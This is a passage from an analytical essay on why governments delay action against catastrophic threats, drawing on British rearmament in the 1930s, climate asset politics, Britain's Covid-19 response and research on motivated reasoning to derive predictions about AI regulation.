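Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the rich* that taxes on the wealthy rise sharply only because of mass warfare, in which a state that conscripts ordinary people to fight comes under pressure to "conscript" wealth as well. If so, a war would cost the rich more than a peacetime build-up. Wealthy people who thought that arms would deter an enemy would have a selfish reason to pay for them, while those who thought that arms would provoke one, or that concessions would satisfy it, would have a selfish reason to refuse. The policy they preferred would therefore depend on how they expected the enemy to respond, as well as on their interests.

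### Britain from 1935 to 1939

By 1935 British politicians were realizing that Nazi Germany was a serious threat, according to *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026). They disagreed about how fast to rearm and how much economic damage to accept. Marzian and Trebesch note that public debt exceeded 150% of GDP, much of it left over from the First World War, and that unemployment was above 10%.

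Neville Chamberlain, a former businessman, was chancellor of the exchequer until 1937 and then prime minister. He raised defence spending, but cautiously. Winston Churchill, a Conservative outside the government, wanted a Ministry of Supply with powers to compel industry. In July 1936 he suggested devoting up to 30% of industrial capacity to arms, and accepted that this would make ordinary life less comfortable. In October a planning committee under the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, described what a war with Germany in 1939 might look like if German arms production stayed far ahead of Britain's.

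Chamberlain rejected Churchill's approach in a letter to his sister a few weeks later. Tinline quotes his prediction that it would do trade an injury "from which it would take generations to recover", destroy business confidence and "cripple the revenue". This is unusually good evidence for an interest account, because he was writing privately and had no need of a respectable excuse. But any government that depended on private investment would worry about trade, confidence and revenue, whoever owned the factories. Tinline thinks Chamberlain also feared a coercive state that would crowd out industry and trample on liberties, which is closer to Narizny's theory. In the same letter, Chamberlain wrote that he did not think war was imminent, so he may have underestimated the danger as well.

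British defence spending rose from 2.5% of gross national product (a measure close to GDP) in 1935 to 3.8% in 1937. This rise of 1.3 percentage points in two years was faster than the typical build-up in Marzian and Trebesch's data, which took five years to add about 1.5 points. But it was slow compared with Germany's build-up, which was many times larger. The German government paid for much of that with "Mefo bills", a form of credit from arms makers and banks that was kept out of the official budget.

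Britain, by contrast, kept its budget balanced and reduced its debt relative to GDP until late in the decade. It froze spending on education and social programmes to make room for arms, but the Treasury regularly vetoed further requests from defence experts. Marzian and Trebesch call this a grave mistake "with the benefit of hindsight". The planners' warning of October 1936 is better evidence that the response was slow, because ministers could have acted on it at the time. However, Tinline credits this caution with avoiding an economic crash and concentrating money on air defence, including radar, although it left Britain vulnerable in 1940.

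Resistance to borrowing weakened first. After 1937 the government ran large deficits and spending accelerated. In March 1939 German troops entered Prague, breaking the agreement Chamberlain had made with Hitler at Munich six months earlier. That spring the government finally agreed to create a Ministry of Supply and introduce conscription.

The class explanation only partly fits party politics. Labour's support for rearmament grew partly because war production made state planning respectable, which fits Narizny's theory. But the party was split in 1936. Hugh Dalton wanted to press ahead with rearmament, while Clement Attlee, the party's leader, feared that militarism would bring fascism to Britain. No left-wing government held office in the 1930s after August 1931, so we cannot know how fast one would have rearmed.

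Conservatives were divided too. Fleming (2015) found that "diehard" Conservative MPs wanted faster rearmament, mainly to preserve Britain's position as a world power. These MPs were on the right of the party and had no obvious liking for progressive taxes, so a simple class account would predict that they opposed rearmament.

### Misreading Hitler, fearing bombers or buying time

The reversal of 1939 is easier to explain as the correction of a mistaken belief. State control of industry threatened business as much after the fall of Prague as before it, but the evidence about Hitler's aims had changed. Tinline describes Chamberlain as unable to believe that Hitler wanted war. Chamberlain could despise Hitler and still expect to reach a settlement with him. Engelsberg Ideas' *Nothing is worse than an inconclusive peace* quotes him calling Hitler's Germany "the bully of Europe" in March 1935.

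The interest account is consistent with the reversal, because even the factory owner in the invented case supports rearmament once the danger looks large enough. But then the timing depends on beliefs, and interests affect how much evidence leaders need before they act. This is a weaker claim than saying that leaders delay regardless of what they believe.

Misperception can also delay action by exaggerating a threat. In September 1938 the Chiefs of Staff warned the Cabinet to expect 500 to 600 tons of German explosives a day if war came. German bombers dropped far less than this on an average day even during the Blitz of 1940–41. The military theorist J.F.C. Fuller predicted that London would collapse into madness and that terror would sweep the government away. Such forecasts made war look unbearable and concessions look minor by comparison. They should also have made air defence more urgent,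 and Britain did give it priority. The exaggeration therefore better explains why Britain avoided a confrontation than why the Treasury refused money for weapons.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, deny that British leaders misread the danger. States may make concessions to settle an opponent's grievances, to free themselves to deal with a greater enemy, or to gain time to rearm and find allies, and Ripsman and Levy think Britain's aim was mainly to gain time. Its leaders believed that the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour by March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. They did not expect to avoid war altogether. If this is right, delaying the confrontation was reasonable given the information they had.

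The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* gives some support to this view, noting that by the late 1930s almost every important figure in the government or the Conservative Party knew Britain had to spend on defence. Britain also faced Italy in the Mediterranean and Japan in Asia, and war with one enemy would probably have brought in the others.

A government trying to gain time to rearm should use that time fully, but Treasury vetoes and Chamberlain's view in 1936 that war was not imminent do not suggest that Britain was hurrying to prepare. In March 1938 the economist John Maynard Keynes complained of "paralysis of will", which does not fit a government following a timetable. A defender of the view that Britain was gaining time could reply that ministers regarded economic stability as a "fourth arm of defence", because Britain could win a long war only if it could still pay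 for imports. That would make financial caution part of the military plan. Historians have not settled the matter. *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009) is an exchange in which three scholars replied to Ripsman and Levy's interpretation.

In *When states appease*, Trubowitz and Harris attribute the policy to different interests. They argue that leaders appease when security needs conflict with their domestic priorities, and that Chamberlain had strong party and electoral reasons to spend on domestic programmes. The freeze on education and social spending is some evidence against this, though without appeasement he might have had to cut that spending.

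Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament policy, concluded that appeasement reflected a national attitude and that neither Chamberlain nor his predecessor, Stanley Baldwin, had tricked or bullied the country into it. The Chiefs of Staff largely supported appeasement too, although they had professional reasons to want more weapons. Their support suggests that ministers were doing more than protecting wealthy taxpayers, but it does not mean that the chiefs welcomed the Treasury's limits.

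### Which documents could separate the explanations

The most useful documents are private ones that officials wrote before they knew how events would turn out. Once war began, anyone who had supported concessions had a reason to claim they had been buying time. Gibbs's reference list identifies several of the relevant series.

| Explanation | Where to look | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
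| Protecting the economic order | Treasury files and Chamberlain's letters to his sisters | Objections to lasting taxes or state control from people who expected war soon |
| Misreading Hitler's aims | Minutes of the Cabinet's Foreign Policy Committee, 1936–39 | Private forecasts that a settlement would last, which ministers dropped after March 1939 |
| Overestimating German bombing | Memoranda of the Chiefs of Staff and Air Ministry files | Ministers citing the bombing forecast as their reason for a concession |
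| Buying time | Cabinet conclusions and papers of the committee on defence policy and requirements | Plans from before a concession that gave a date by which Britain would be ready to fight |

Financial caution is the hardest evidence to interpret. Treasury officials could be thinking about strategy, as when they warned that rearmament would use up the gold Britain needed to import food in a long war, or about the economic order, as when they warned that income tax would never come down again. Cabinet minutes may record both warnings as concern about cost. Gibbs warns that these minutes show the Treasury limiting total spending but little of what happened inside departments afterwards, so historians also need the departments' own files.

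Even with access to archives, historians may disagree. In *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, the historian Richard Evans describes how historians became more sympathetic to the appeasers in the 1960s. New documents were one reason, but so were a thaw in the Cold War and Britain's loss of global power, which made the limits on Chamberlain's choices easier to see.

### When a remedy would wipe out an asset

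Rearmament might have reduced British owners' income and control, but it would not have made most of their property worthless, as climate policy can do to an oil field. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate politics as a conflict between owners of two kinds of asset. Oil fields and beef farms lose value if governments cut emissions, while coastal property and fisheries lose value if they do not. Their definition of assets includes labour, so it covers a coal miner's job as well as a coal company's mine.

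They call the conflict "existential" when owners might completely lose something of central importance to them. People facing such a loss have reason to fight a policy even if it would benefit society as a whole. A free rider, by contrast, leaves the work to other countries but is glad if they do it. Saudi Arabia, which tried to undermine an international scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, stood to lose from other countries' efforts because they would reduce the value of its oil.

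In this theory, assets give their owners political power as well as income, so a policy that reduces the value of fossil fuels also weakens its future opponents. Green (2025), in *Existential Politics*, therefore proposes using tax, finance and trade rules to create more owners of green assets, who are still relatively few and weak. By the same reasoning, when action is delayed, the owners of threatened assets keep the political power to obstruct it.

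Compensation can sometimes end the conflict. Colgan and colleagues compare fossil fuels with slavery, where abolition destroyed the wealth that the law had let owners hold in other people. Britain's Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. Compensating owners is harder when they expect a better offer later, because they gain by holding out. Compensation would not work for the taxes in Narizny's theory, since repaying the rich for a progressive tax would cancel its effect.

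Colgan and colleagues support their theory with examples rather than a statistical test. The theory better explains why fossil fuel companies resist climate policy than how much of the delay they cause.

### The prediction for AI

In AI, the main assets at stake are chips, data centres, trained models and shares in the companies that own them. A cap on the computing power used for training could sharply reduce the value of data centres. A law that let the government decide what companies may train would take control from the companies' owners, even if no data centre lost value. Incident reporting and safety audits would have neither effect. If protecting the economic order causes delay, governments should take longer to adopt caps or state control than equally useful measures that preserve asset values and owners' control. On Narizny's version of the argument, left-wing governments should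 also adopt the more intrusive measures sooner than conservative ones.

A cap is harder to enforce and to reverse than an audit, so it may take longer for those reasons alone. Comparing two versions of the same cap, one with compensation for data-centre owners and one without, would be more informative. If only the version with compensation passed, the owners' losses would be a likely cause of the delay. If both stalled, disbelief in the danger or concern about public spending would be more plausible.

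The theory also predicts that governments will act fast when AI threatens the economic order and the remedy does not. For example, officials could respond to AI-assisted attacks on banks by improving security, without changing who owns anything. However, governments might also act fast because bank fraud is familiar and its victims are easy to see, as the misperception account would predict. A fast response is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless governments respond more slowly to a similarly familiar danger whose remedy is more of a threat to the economic order.

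Catastrophic AI risk is harder to classify because a disaster that killed millions would also destroy property, so owners have reason to fear it. They are in a similar position to British business in 1936, when both the danger and the proposed remedy threatened the existing order. Which threat worries them more depends on how likely they think the disaster is and whether they expect the remedy to prevent it.

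## How misjudging a threat delays action: growth, precedent and Covid-19

Owners and officials can respond only to the danger they perceive. Their estimate depends on how they extrapolate trends, which past cases come to mind, what their staff tell them and how calm the people around them seem. Any of these can mislead even someone who has nothing to gain from the mistake.

### Underestimating growth

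Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

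Suppose that AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It reaches 8 hours after a year and 64 hours after two. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two in the first four months and assumes linear growth expects 4 hours after a year and 7 after two.

Updating the forecast helps less than one might expect. Suppose that officials want a safety law in force before AI systems can complete 32-hour tasks, and that passing the law takes a year. The systems reach 32 hours in month 20, so the officials have to start by month 8. Every four months they draw a new straight line through the last two results:

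| Month | Task length | Months actually left | Months left on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 16 | 120 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 12 | 56 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 8 |

In month 12 the officials think they have a year to spare, but it is already too late. By month 16 their own forecast also leaves too little time. They revise their estimate at every step as evidence comes in, but they still miss the deadline. A late change of policy can therefore result from an honest mistake.

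The example assumes the doubling continues. Many fast trends flatten, and a cautious forecaster may then be right. The length of the tasks an AI can complete is also not a direct measure of how dangerous it is.

### AI forecasts compared with outcomes

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI progress over the next few years. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their answers with results on three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI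 system would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

The four results all come from one fast-moving field, so they count as little more than a single test. They also do not show that exponential growth bias was the cause, because the forecasters may simply not have foreseen new methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

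Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), connects such errors to catastrophic risk. The median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but one had already done so by the time the institute published the study. An expert who got only that date wrong could therefore have understated the risk fivefold.

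### Correcting the error

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of whether growth bias affects what people want governments to do. The studies were run with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of Covid-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so understated the growth by about 46%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals.

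In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often imagine steady growth, but that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more than participants who had not read the sentences did.

Participants in the third study learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Five doublings would multiply it by 32. One group made this forecast directly, while the other first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second group's final forecasts were about 2.7 times as high, and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

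This last result is more convincing because both groups had the same facts and differed only in whether they worked through them. The three sentences in the second study may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In both studies, chance alone would produce a difference in support this large only about 2% of the time, which is significant by the usual standard but not overwhelming. The studies also measured the opinions of members of the public rather than ministers' policy choices.

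Lammers and colleagues suggest that their correction succeeded, unlike earlier ones, because the virus threatened people personally and dominated the news. If so, a similar correction may work less well for a danger that seems remote, as an AI catastrophe does to many people.

### Judging by remembered cases

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. More English words have K as their third letter than as their first, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and participants thought that more began with K. By the same reasoning, people underrate the risk of disasters they have never experienced and may overrate the risk of those they have just lived through.

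A misleading precedent can do as much harm as having no precedent. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, points out that governments had learned lessons from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to apply them to Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In March 2020, many people still dismissed Covid-19 as being like the flu. Krakovna expects a similar problem with AI, because methods that contain today's systems may fail on more general ones that behave differently.

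### Warnings that weaken on the way up

Ministers and chief executives rarely extrapolate a curve themselves. They rely on staff, who can miss an obvious danger. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why the CIA did not foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979. Its analysts assumed that the Shah would use force if the protests became serious. When he held back, they concluded that the protests were not serious, and only his fall could have proved them wrong.

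In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins studied disasters that surprised organisations whose members already had the information to foresee them. One cause was that departments each held part of the information and nobody was responsible for combining it. Another was that staff had reasons not to pass on bad news. Bazerman and Watkins also blamed interest groups that block remedies, so their theory combines the misperception and interest accounts.

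Small distortions add up as a warning passes through a government. If a scientist thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance and three officials in turn each reduce the figure by a third, the minister hears about 6%. The officials may have selfish motives, such as not wanting to seem alarmist, but the minister is honestly mistaken. Better information would change the minister's decision if it reached the minister undistorted.

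### Taking other people's calm as evidence

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People who are uncertain look to others while trying to appear calm themselves, so each may take the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

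Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He expected no equivalent signal before AI reached general human-level abilities, and thought people who waited for one would wait too long.

A student who stays seated may believe there is no fire, or may suspect one but fear embarrassment. In the second case, the student has judged the danger correctly and stays seated to avoid embarrassment, which fits the explanation based on interests better than the one based on misperception. Yudkowsky's alarm would help in both cases, while a private briefing would help only in the first.

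### Three delays in Britain's Covid-19 response

Many of the same people in the British government delayed action on Covid-19 three times in a year, although they knew much more about the virus the second and third times. If ignorance had been the main cause, they should have acted sooner as they learned more. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025.

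| Delay | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, first met on 22 January | Advisory restrictions on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March |
| Autumn 2020, England | SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September | Four-week lockdown from 5 November |
| December 2020 | Cases rose rapidly as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread | Christmas plans cut back on 19 December, lockdown in England from 6 January |

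In January 2020 Covid-19 was a "low priority" in Downing Street, where Brexit and a Cabinet reshuffle were among the competing concerns, according to evidence that Lee Cain, then its communications chief, gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 14 February the Treasury sent the new chancellor, Rishi Sunak, an estimate of the economic damage. It predicted that GDP would be only 0.6% to 1.3% lower than expected by 2021, even if the virus infected between a quarter and half of the workforce, according to the Inquiry's counsel at a hearing (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). GDP actually fell by about a tenth in 2020, partly because of the lockdowns. Treasury officials had every reason to care about the economy, so this error is hard to explain by economic interest. A correct forecast would have given them a strong economic reason to want the virus contained early.

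In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames limited testing, which hid how far the virus had spread, and misleading assurances from the health department that the country was ready. The BBC reports that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, repeatedly gave the Cabinet such assurances. Some expertise also went unused. Hallett (2025) reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the Scottish government's chief scientist for health played no part in the response until March, and doubted that he would have had "much traction" if he had spoken up more.

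Hallett concludes that ministers failed to appreciate the level of risk. All four UK governments (in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast) knew early on that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of people would catch the virus and very many would die, which complicates the case for misperception. But ministers could have known this figure and still thought the outcome remote, because a worst-case figure doesn't include the probability of the worst case.

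The government's later response also favours misperception as the explanation for the delay. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had thought. Ten days later it imposed a lockdown, despite the enormous cost to business. A government that had been hiding its real reasons for waiting would probably have found new excuses to wait. But ministers' political incentives had also changed, because voters would have blamed them for overwhelmed hospitals.

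The Inquiry found that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. This implies a total of about 25,000 instead of 48,000, so the last week of delay nearly doubled deaths. The estimate comes from a model and depends on how people would have behaved that week, but it still shows how many deaths a short delay can cause when infections are growing exponentially.

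By September 2020 ministers had better data, more tests and the experience of the spring, so neither growth bias nor a lack of precedent explains a second delay well. Hallett calls the repeated failures "inexcusable". In *Covid Inquiry*, the local blogger Owl (2025) reproduces findings that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, repeatedly changed his mind during September and October and kept rejecting the circuit breaker. He chose weaker measures, such as limiting gatherings to six people, which SAGE had warned were unlikely to work.

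The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan left-wing outlet, objects that the Inquiry blames a chaotic culture in Downing Street and neglects the government's determination to keep the economy open. Some evidence supports this. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July although advisers had called the move high-risk. In August the government subsidised restaurant meals through Sunak's "Eat Out to Help Out" scheme, which it devised without scientific advice. The BBC reports that Sunak told critics the scheme had prevented "devastating" job losses. Concern about jobs and business clearly influenced policy, and not asking the scientists made the danger easier to overlook.

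But waiting was a poor way to protect the economy. Suppose a two-week circuit breaker would have made the four-week lockdown unnecessary. Waiting then reduces the expected time under lockdown only if the chance of needing the longer one is below 50%. With cases rising and winter approaching, it was optimistic to assume the chance was that low. The economic motive explains the delay best if Johnson also believed, or hoped, that the wave would subside. His changes of mind fit better with someone who thought the costs and benefits were close than with someone firmly protecting business. The benefit of a circuit breaker was also uncertain, since the Inquiry says only that one "might conceivably" have avoided the November lockdown.

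The other governments provide a rough version of the fourth test, which compares equally informed decision-makers. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Officials in Wales received clear advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but did not ask for modelling of a short lockdown until 11 October or start one until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions and a divided executive chose four. It later extended them for a week, let them lapse for a week, during which cases rose by 25%, and then brought them back for two weeks.

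A simple version of the interest account does not predict this pattern. Scotland and Wales both had governments to the left of Johnson's, and both relied on the UK government for large-scale support to businesses, but one acted much faster than the other. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the virus's spread and in how well each government turned advice into decisions. Failing to turn advice into decisions is a failure of the fourth and fifth steps of a response more than of belief.

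When ministers delayed in December 2020, they had been through two waves and knew that late lockdowns cost lives, but they did not at first know how fast the Alpha variant would spread. Scientists formally identified Alpha only that month. The Inquiry calls a more transmissible variant "entirely foreseeable", but finds that all four governments failed to recognise the threat from Alpha.

Until 19 December, all four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas. A later comment on Krakovna's post blames political reluctance to "cancel Christmas". That fits an explanation based on interests, in which governments of different parties all wanted to avoid becoming unpopular. The comment does not mention protecting investors or the economic order. Knowledge improved quickly after 19 December, but England did not enter full lockdown for another 18 days. Christina Pagel, a health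 researcher, says her group called for one almost two weeks before the government acted.

Vaccines made this delay harder to justify than the earlier ones. Before there was a vaccine, a lockdown might only have postponed an infection, but now it could give someone time to become protected. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, and more than 25 million people had received at least one dose by mid-March. According to an evidence document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), daily deaths in the second wave peaked at 1,820 on 20 January, and the wave killed more people than the first. The Inquiry's summary doesn't estimate how many deaths the autumn and December delays caused.

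When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four governments postponed lifting restrictions to give the vaccination programme more time. They seem to have corrected their view of the threat by then, but waiting had also become politically easier because vaccines offered a visible way out.

Misperception therefore explains the delay in early 2020 well, but only partly explains the two later delays. Economic concerns, optimism and indecision probably all contributed to the autumn delay, and in December unpopularity did too.

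### Would people react late but strongly to AI?

Researchers who worry about AI have drawn opposite lessons from the pandemic. The debate mainly concerns a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years. This should give governments time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued in 2020 that institutions had the same three advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them. For example, Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

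Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with three differences:

1. The pandemic brought many new problems at once, whereas he expected the underlying causes of misbehaviour in AI systems to stay much the same as the systems became more powerful.
2. Institutions took about two months to act on Covid-19. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI, where he expected several years for the relevant decisions.
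3. Nobody could stop new viruses from arising, but developers can use failures in weak AI systems to prevent failures in powerful ones.

Krakovna answered that governments could have predicted the shortage of protective equipment, and Shah conceded that governments had failed at known problems too. This weakened Shah's first point but not his other two.

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the danger doubles. Virus cases that double every three days would double about 20 times in two months if nothing slowed them, which is about a million-fold increase. A capability that doubles every four months grows by only about 40% in two months. Institutions that respond to AI as quickly as they did to Covid-19 would therefore fall much less far behind. But legislatures usually move more slowly. California's SB 53 took almost three years, long enough for more than eight doublings of such a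 capability, or about a 360-fold increase.

Shah also thought AI might never produce a crisis that speeds up decisions. The writer Sammy Martin was more hopeful about crises, arguing in 2020 that people concerned about catastrophic risk had rightly predicted a slow and incoherent response to Covid-19 but had underestimated the reaction that followed. On 1 March one member of their online forum expected between 190 million and 760 million deaths. A few months later, professional forecasters put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. Early overestimates of the hospitalisation rate explained some of the difference, but not the errors about how many people would be infected. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had also doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

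Martin's explanation was that people and governments have a strong aversion to immediate danger. They relax when cases fall and become cautious again when cases rise, which tends to keep an epidemic from growing explosively even without good planning. He accepted that this aversion fades once the danger is no longer imminent and cannot replace preparation.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert had already named the opposite mistake "sleepwalk bias", meaning the assumption that people will walk into a disaster without reacting to it. He suggested that strong reactions are less likely in several circumstances:

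- The disaster arrives too fast.
- People cannot easily see whether it is coming.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out.
- Countries are in conflict or leave the work to each other.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

The response to a pandemic avoids some of these obstacles because deaths and hospital admissions are visible every day, whereas the response to AI could face all five. One reader of Martin's argument also pointed out that his mechanism works best when protecting oneself helps everyone else. Someone who stays at home avoids both catching the virus and passing it on. But an individual who stops using AI gains almost no protection from a catastrophe, and a company that stops training models may lose customers to a rival. So Covid-19 is only weak evidence that people would react as strongly to AI, particularly if they had to act against their own interests.

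Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the most pessimistic. He had treated biosecurity after the pandemic as a test case for AI. In 2022 he wrote that even after millions of deaths, campaigners had made almost no progress towards banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that restricting AI would be much harder because the economic forces behind it are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He therefore doubted that warning events would change much.

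Others replied that Soares was generalising from one failure. Governments acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they fixed computer systems before the year 2000 and began tracking asteroids without waiting for a disaster. Campaigners often need six to ten years to win a major reform, and later events partly support this point. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered US agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy.

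The example is also an imperfect test of warning events. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was never clear evidence that this research was the danger. Soares thought that only a handful of researchers stood to lose from a ban. If he was right, powerful economic interests cannot explain the delay, and uncertainty about the cause, inattention and slow institutions are better explanations.

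## How interests shape beliefs about danger: oil companies and mortgage finance

Growth bias and misleading precedents can fool people who have nothing to gain from being wrong, but people can also make errors that suit them. A motivated misperception is a false belief that someone holds because accepting the truth would be bad for them. When it causes a delay, economic interests and misperception are both correct explanations. The decision-maker sincerely underestimates the danger because of what the remedy would cost.

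The rule in the first section treated the perceived probability and the cost as separate quantities, but here the cost affects the perceived probability. In the earlier invented example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the true risk is 2% a year and a $50 billion remedy halves it. An official who bears the whole loss and the whole cost might believe the 2% if the remedy were free, but lower the estimate by 0.3 percentage points for every $10 billion the remedy costs. At $50 billion, the official would put the risk at 0.5%, expect the remedy to prevent $25 billion in losses, and wait because that is less than the cost. If the cost fell to $30 billion, the official would put the risk at 1.1%, expect the remedy to prevent $55 billion in losses, and act.

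An official whose estimate stayed at 0.5% would still have waited, because the expected loss of $25 billion is less than the remedy's $30 billion cost. Cheaper remedies can therefore change policy more than the simple rule predicts. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, because an observer who saw the price fall and the policy change might conclude that the official had known the true risk all along.

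### Three routes from interest to error

An interest can lead to a mistaken belief in at least three ways:

1. People believe what suits them.
2. People avoid finding out.
3. Others who profit from doubt mislead them.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memories and the evidence for one, and judge what they find by uneven standards. In one of her experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men's coffee drinking made no such difference. If Kunda is right, wishful thinking is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is.

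*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) reviews later experiments, many of which paid people for accuracy. In two of them, participants learned in stages how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their estimates of their rank too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain it. In another experiment, Guy Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price, and their predictions of the price varied with what they stood to gain. Because Mayraz had set the stakes, the stakes probably shaped the beliefs rather than the reverse.

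People can avoid unwelcome information without any false reasoning. Some participants in the IQ experiments paid not to learn their exact score. Investors look up their portfolios more often on days when the market has risen, and many people decline HIV tests even where testing is anonymous and healthcare is universal. An organisation can do the same by not commissioning a study that might bring bad news.

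People with an interest in avoiding action can mislead those who decide, so the mistaken belief is held by someone other than the party who benefits from it. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) traced how a small group of scientists, some with ties to the tobacco industry, disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They only had to make the science look unsettled, not prove that any of these was harmless, because governments could then wait for more research.

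What would end the delay depends on how interests shape beliefs. More evidence helps least when people are motivated to discount it, and changing what they stand to gain or lose may help more. If people avoid learning about a danger, compulsory testing counters that. If someone is misleading the public, independent research or penalties for deception would help.

### How denial spreads through a group

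Bénabou wanted to explain why whole organisations sometimes ignore warnings together, even though one manager's wishful thinking should do little harm if colleagues point out the mistake. In his model, members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it, which rules out the familiar explanation that people copy colleagues who seem to know more. Each member cares both about the eventual result and about how they feel about the future in the meantime, so ignoring bad news gives them some hope but leads to worse decisions.

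Suppose the managers of a bank are deciding whether to keep buying mortgages. They think the market is 80% likely to be sound. If they all buy, each gains 10 points if the market is sound and loses 10 if it is unsound. A fifth of each manager's gain or loss depends on his own decision, and four-fifths on his colleagues' decisions. Buying also takes effort, which counts as a loss of 1 point. Expecting a gain or loss affects a manager's mood now a quarter as much as the result itself will affect him later. The managers then receive a clear warning that the market is unsound.

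If his colleagues heed it and stop buying, a manager who also stops ends up with 0 points. One who ignores it loses 1 point to the effort and later 2 more on his own purchases, but gains 2.5 from false hope in the meantime. His total is −0.5, so he does better to heed it too.

If his colleagues ignore the warning, he loses at least 8 points whatever he does. Facing the facts adds 2 points of dread, for a total of −10. If he ignores the warning too, he loses 10 points, plus 1 for the effort of doing so. But he can still half-believe in the original 80% chance, which gives him 1.5 points of hope and a total of −9.5, so he now does better to ignore the warning.

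| | He faces the facts | He ignores the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face the facts | 0 | −0.5 |
| Colleagues ignore the warning | −10 | −9.5 |

Realism and denial therefore both sustain themselves, although in an unsound market each manager is 9.5 points worse off when everyone is in denial. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Both patterns are possible when

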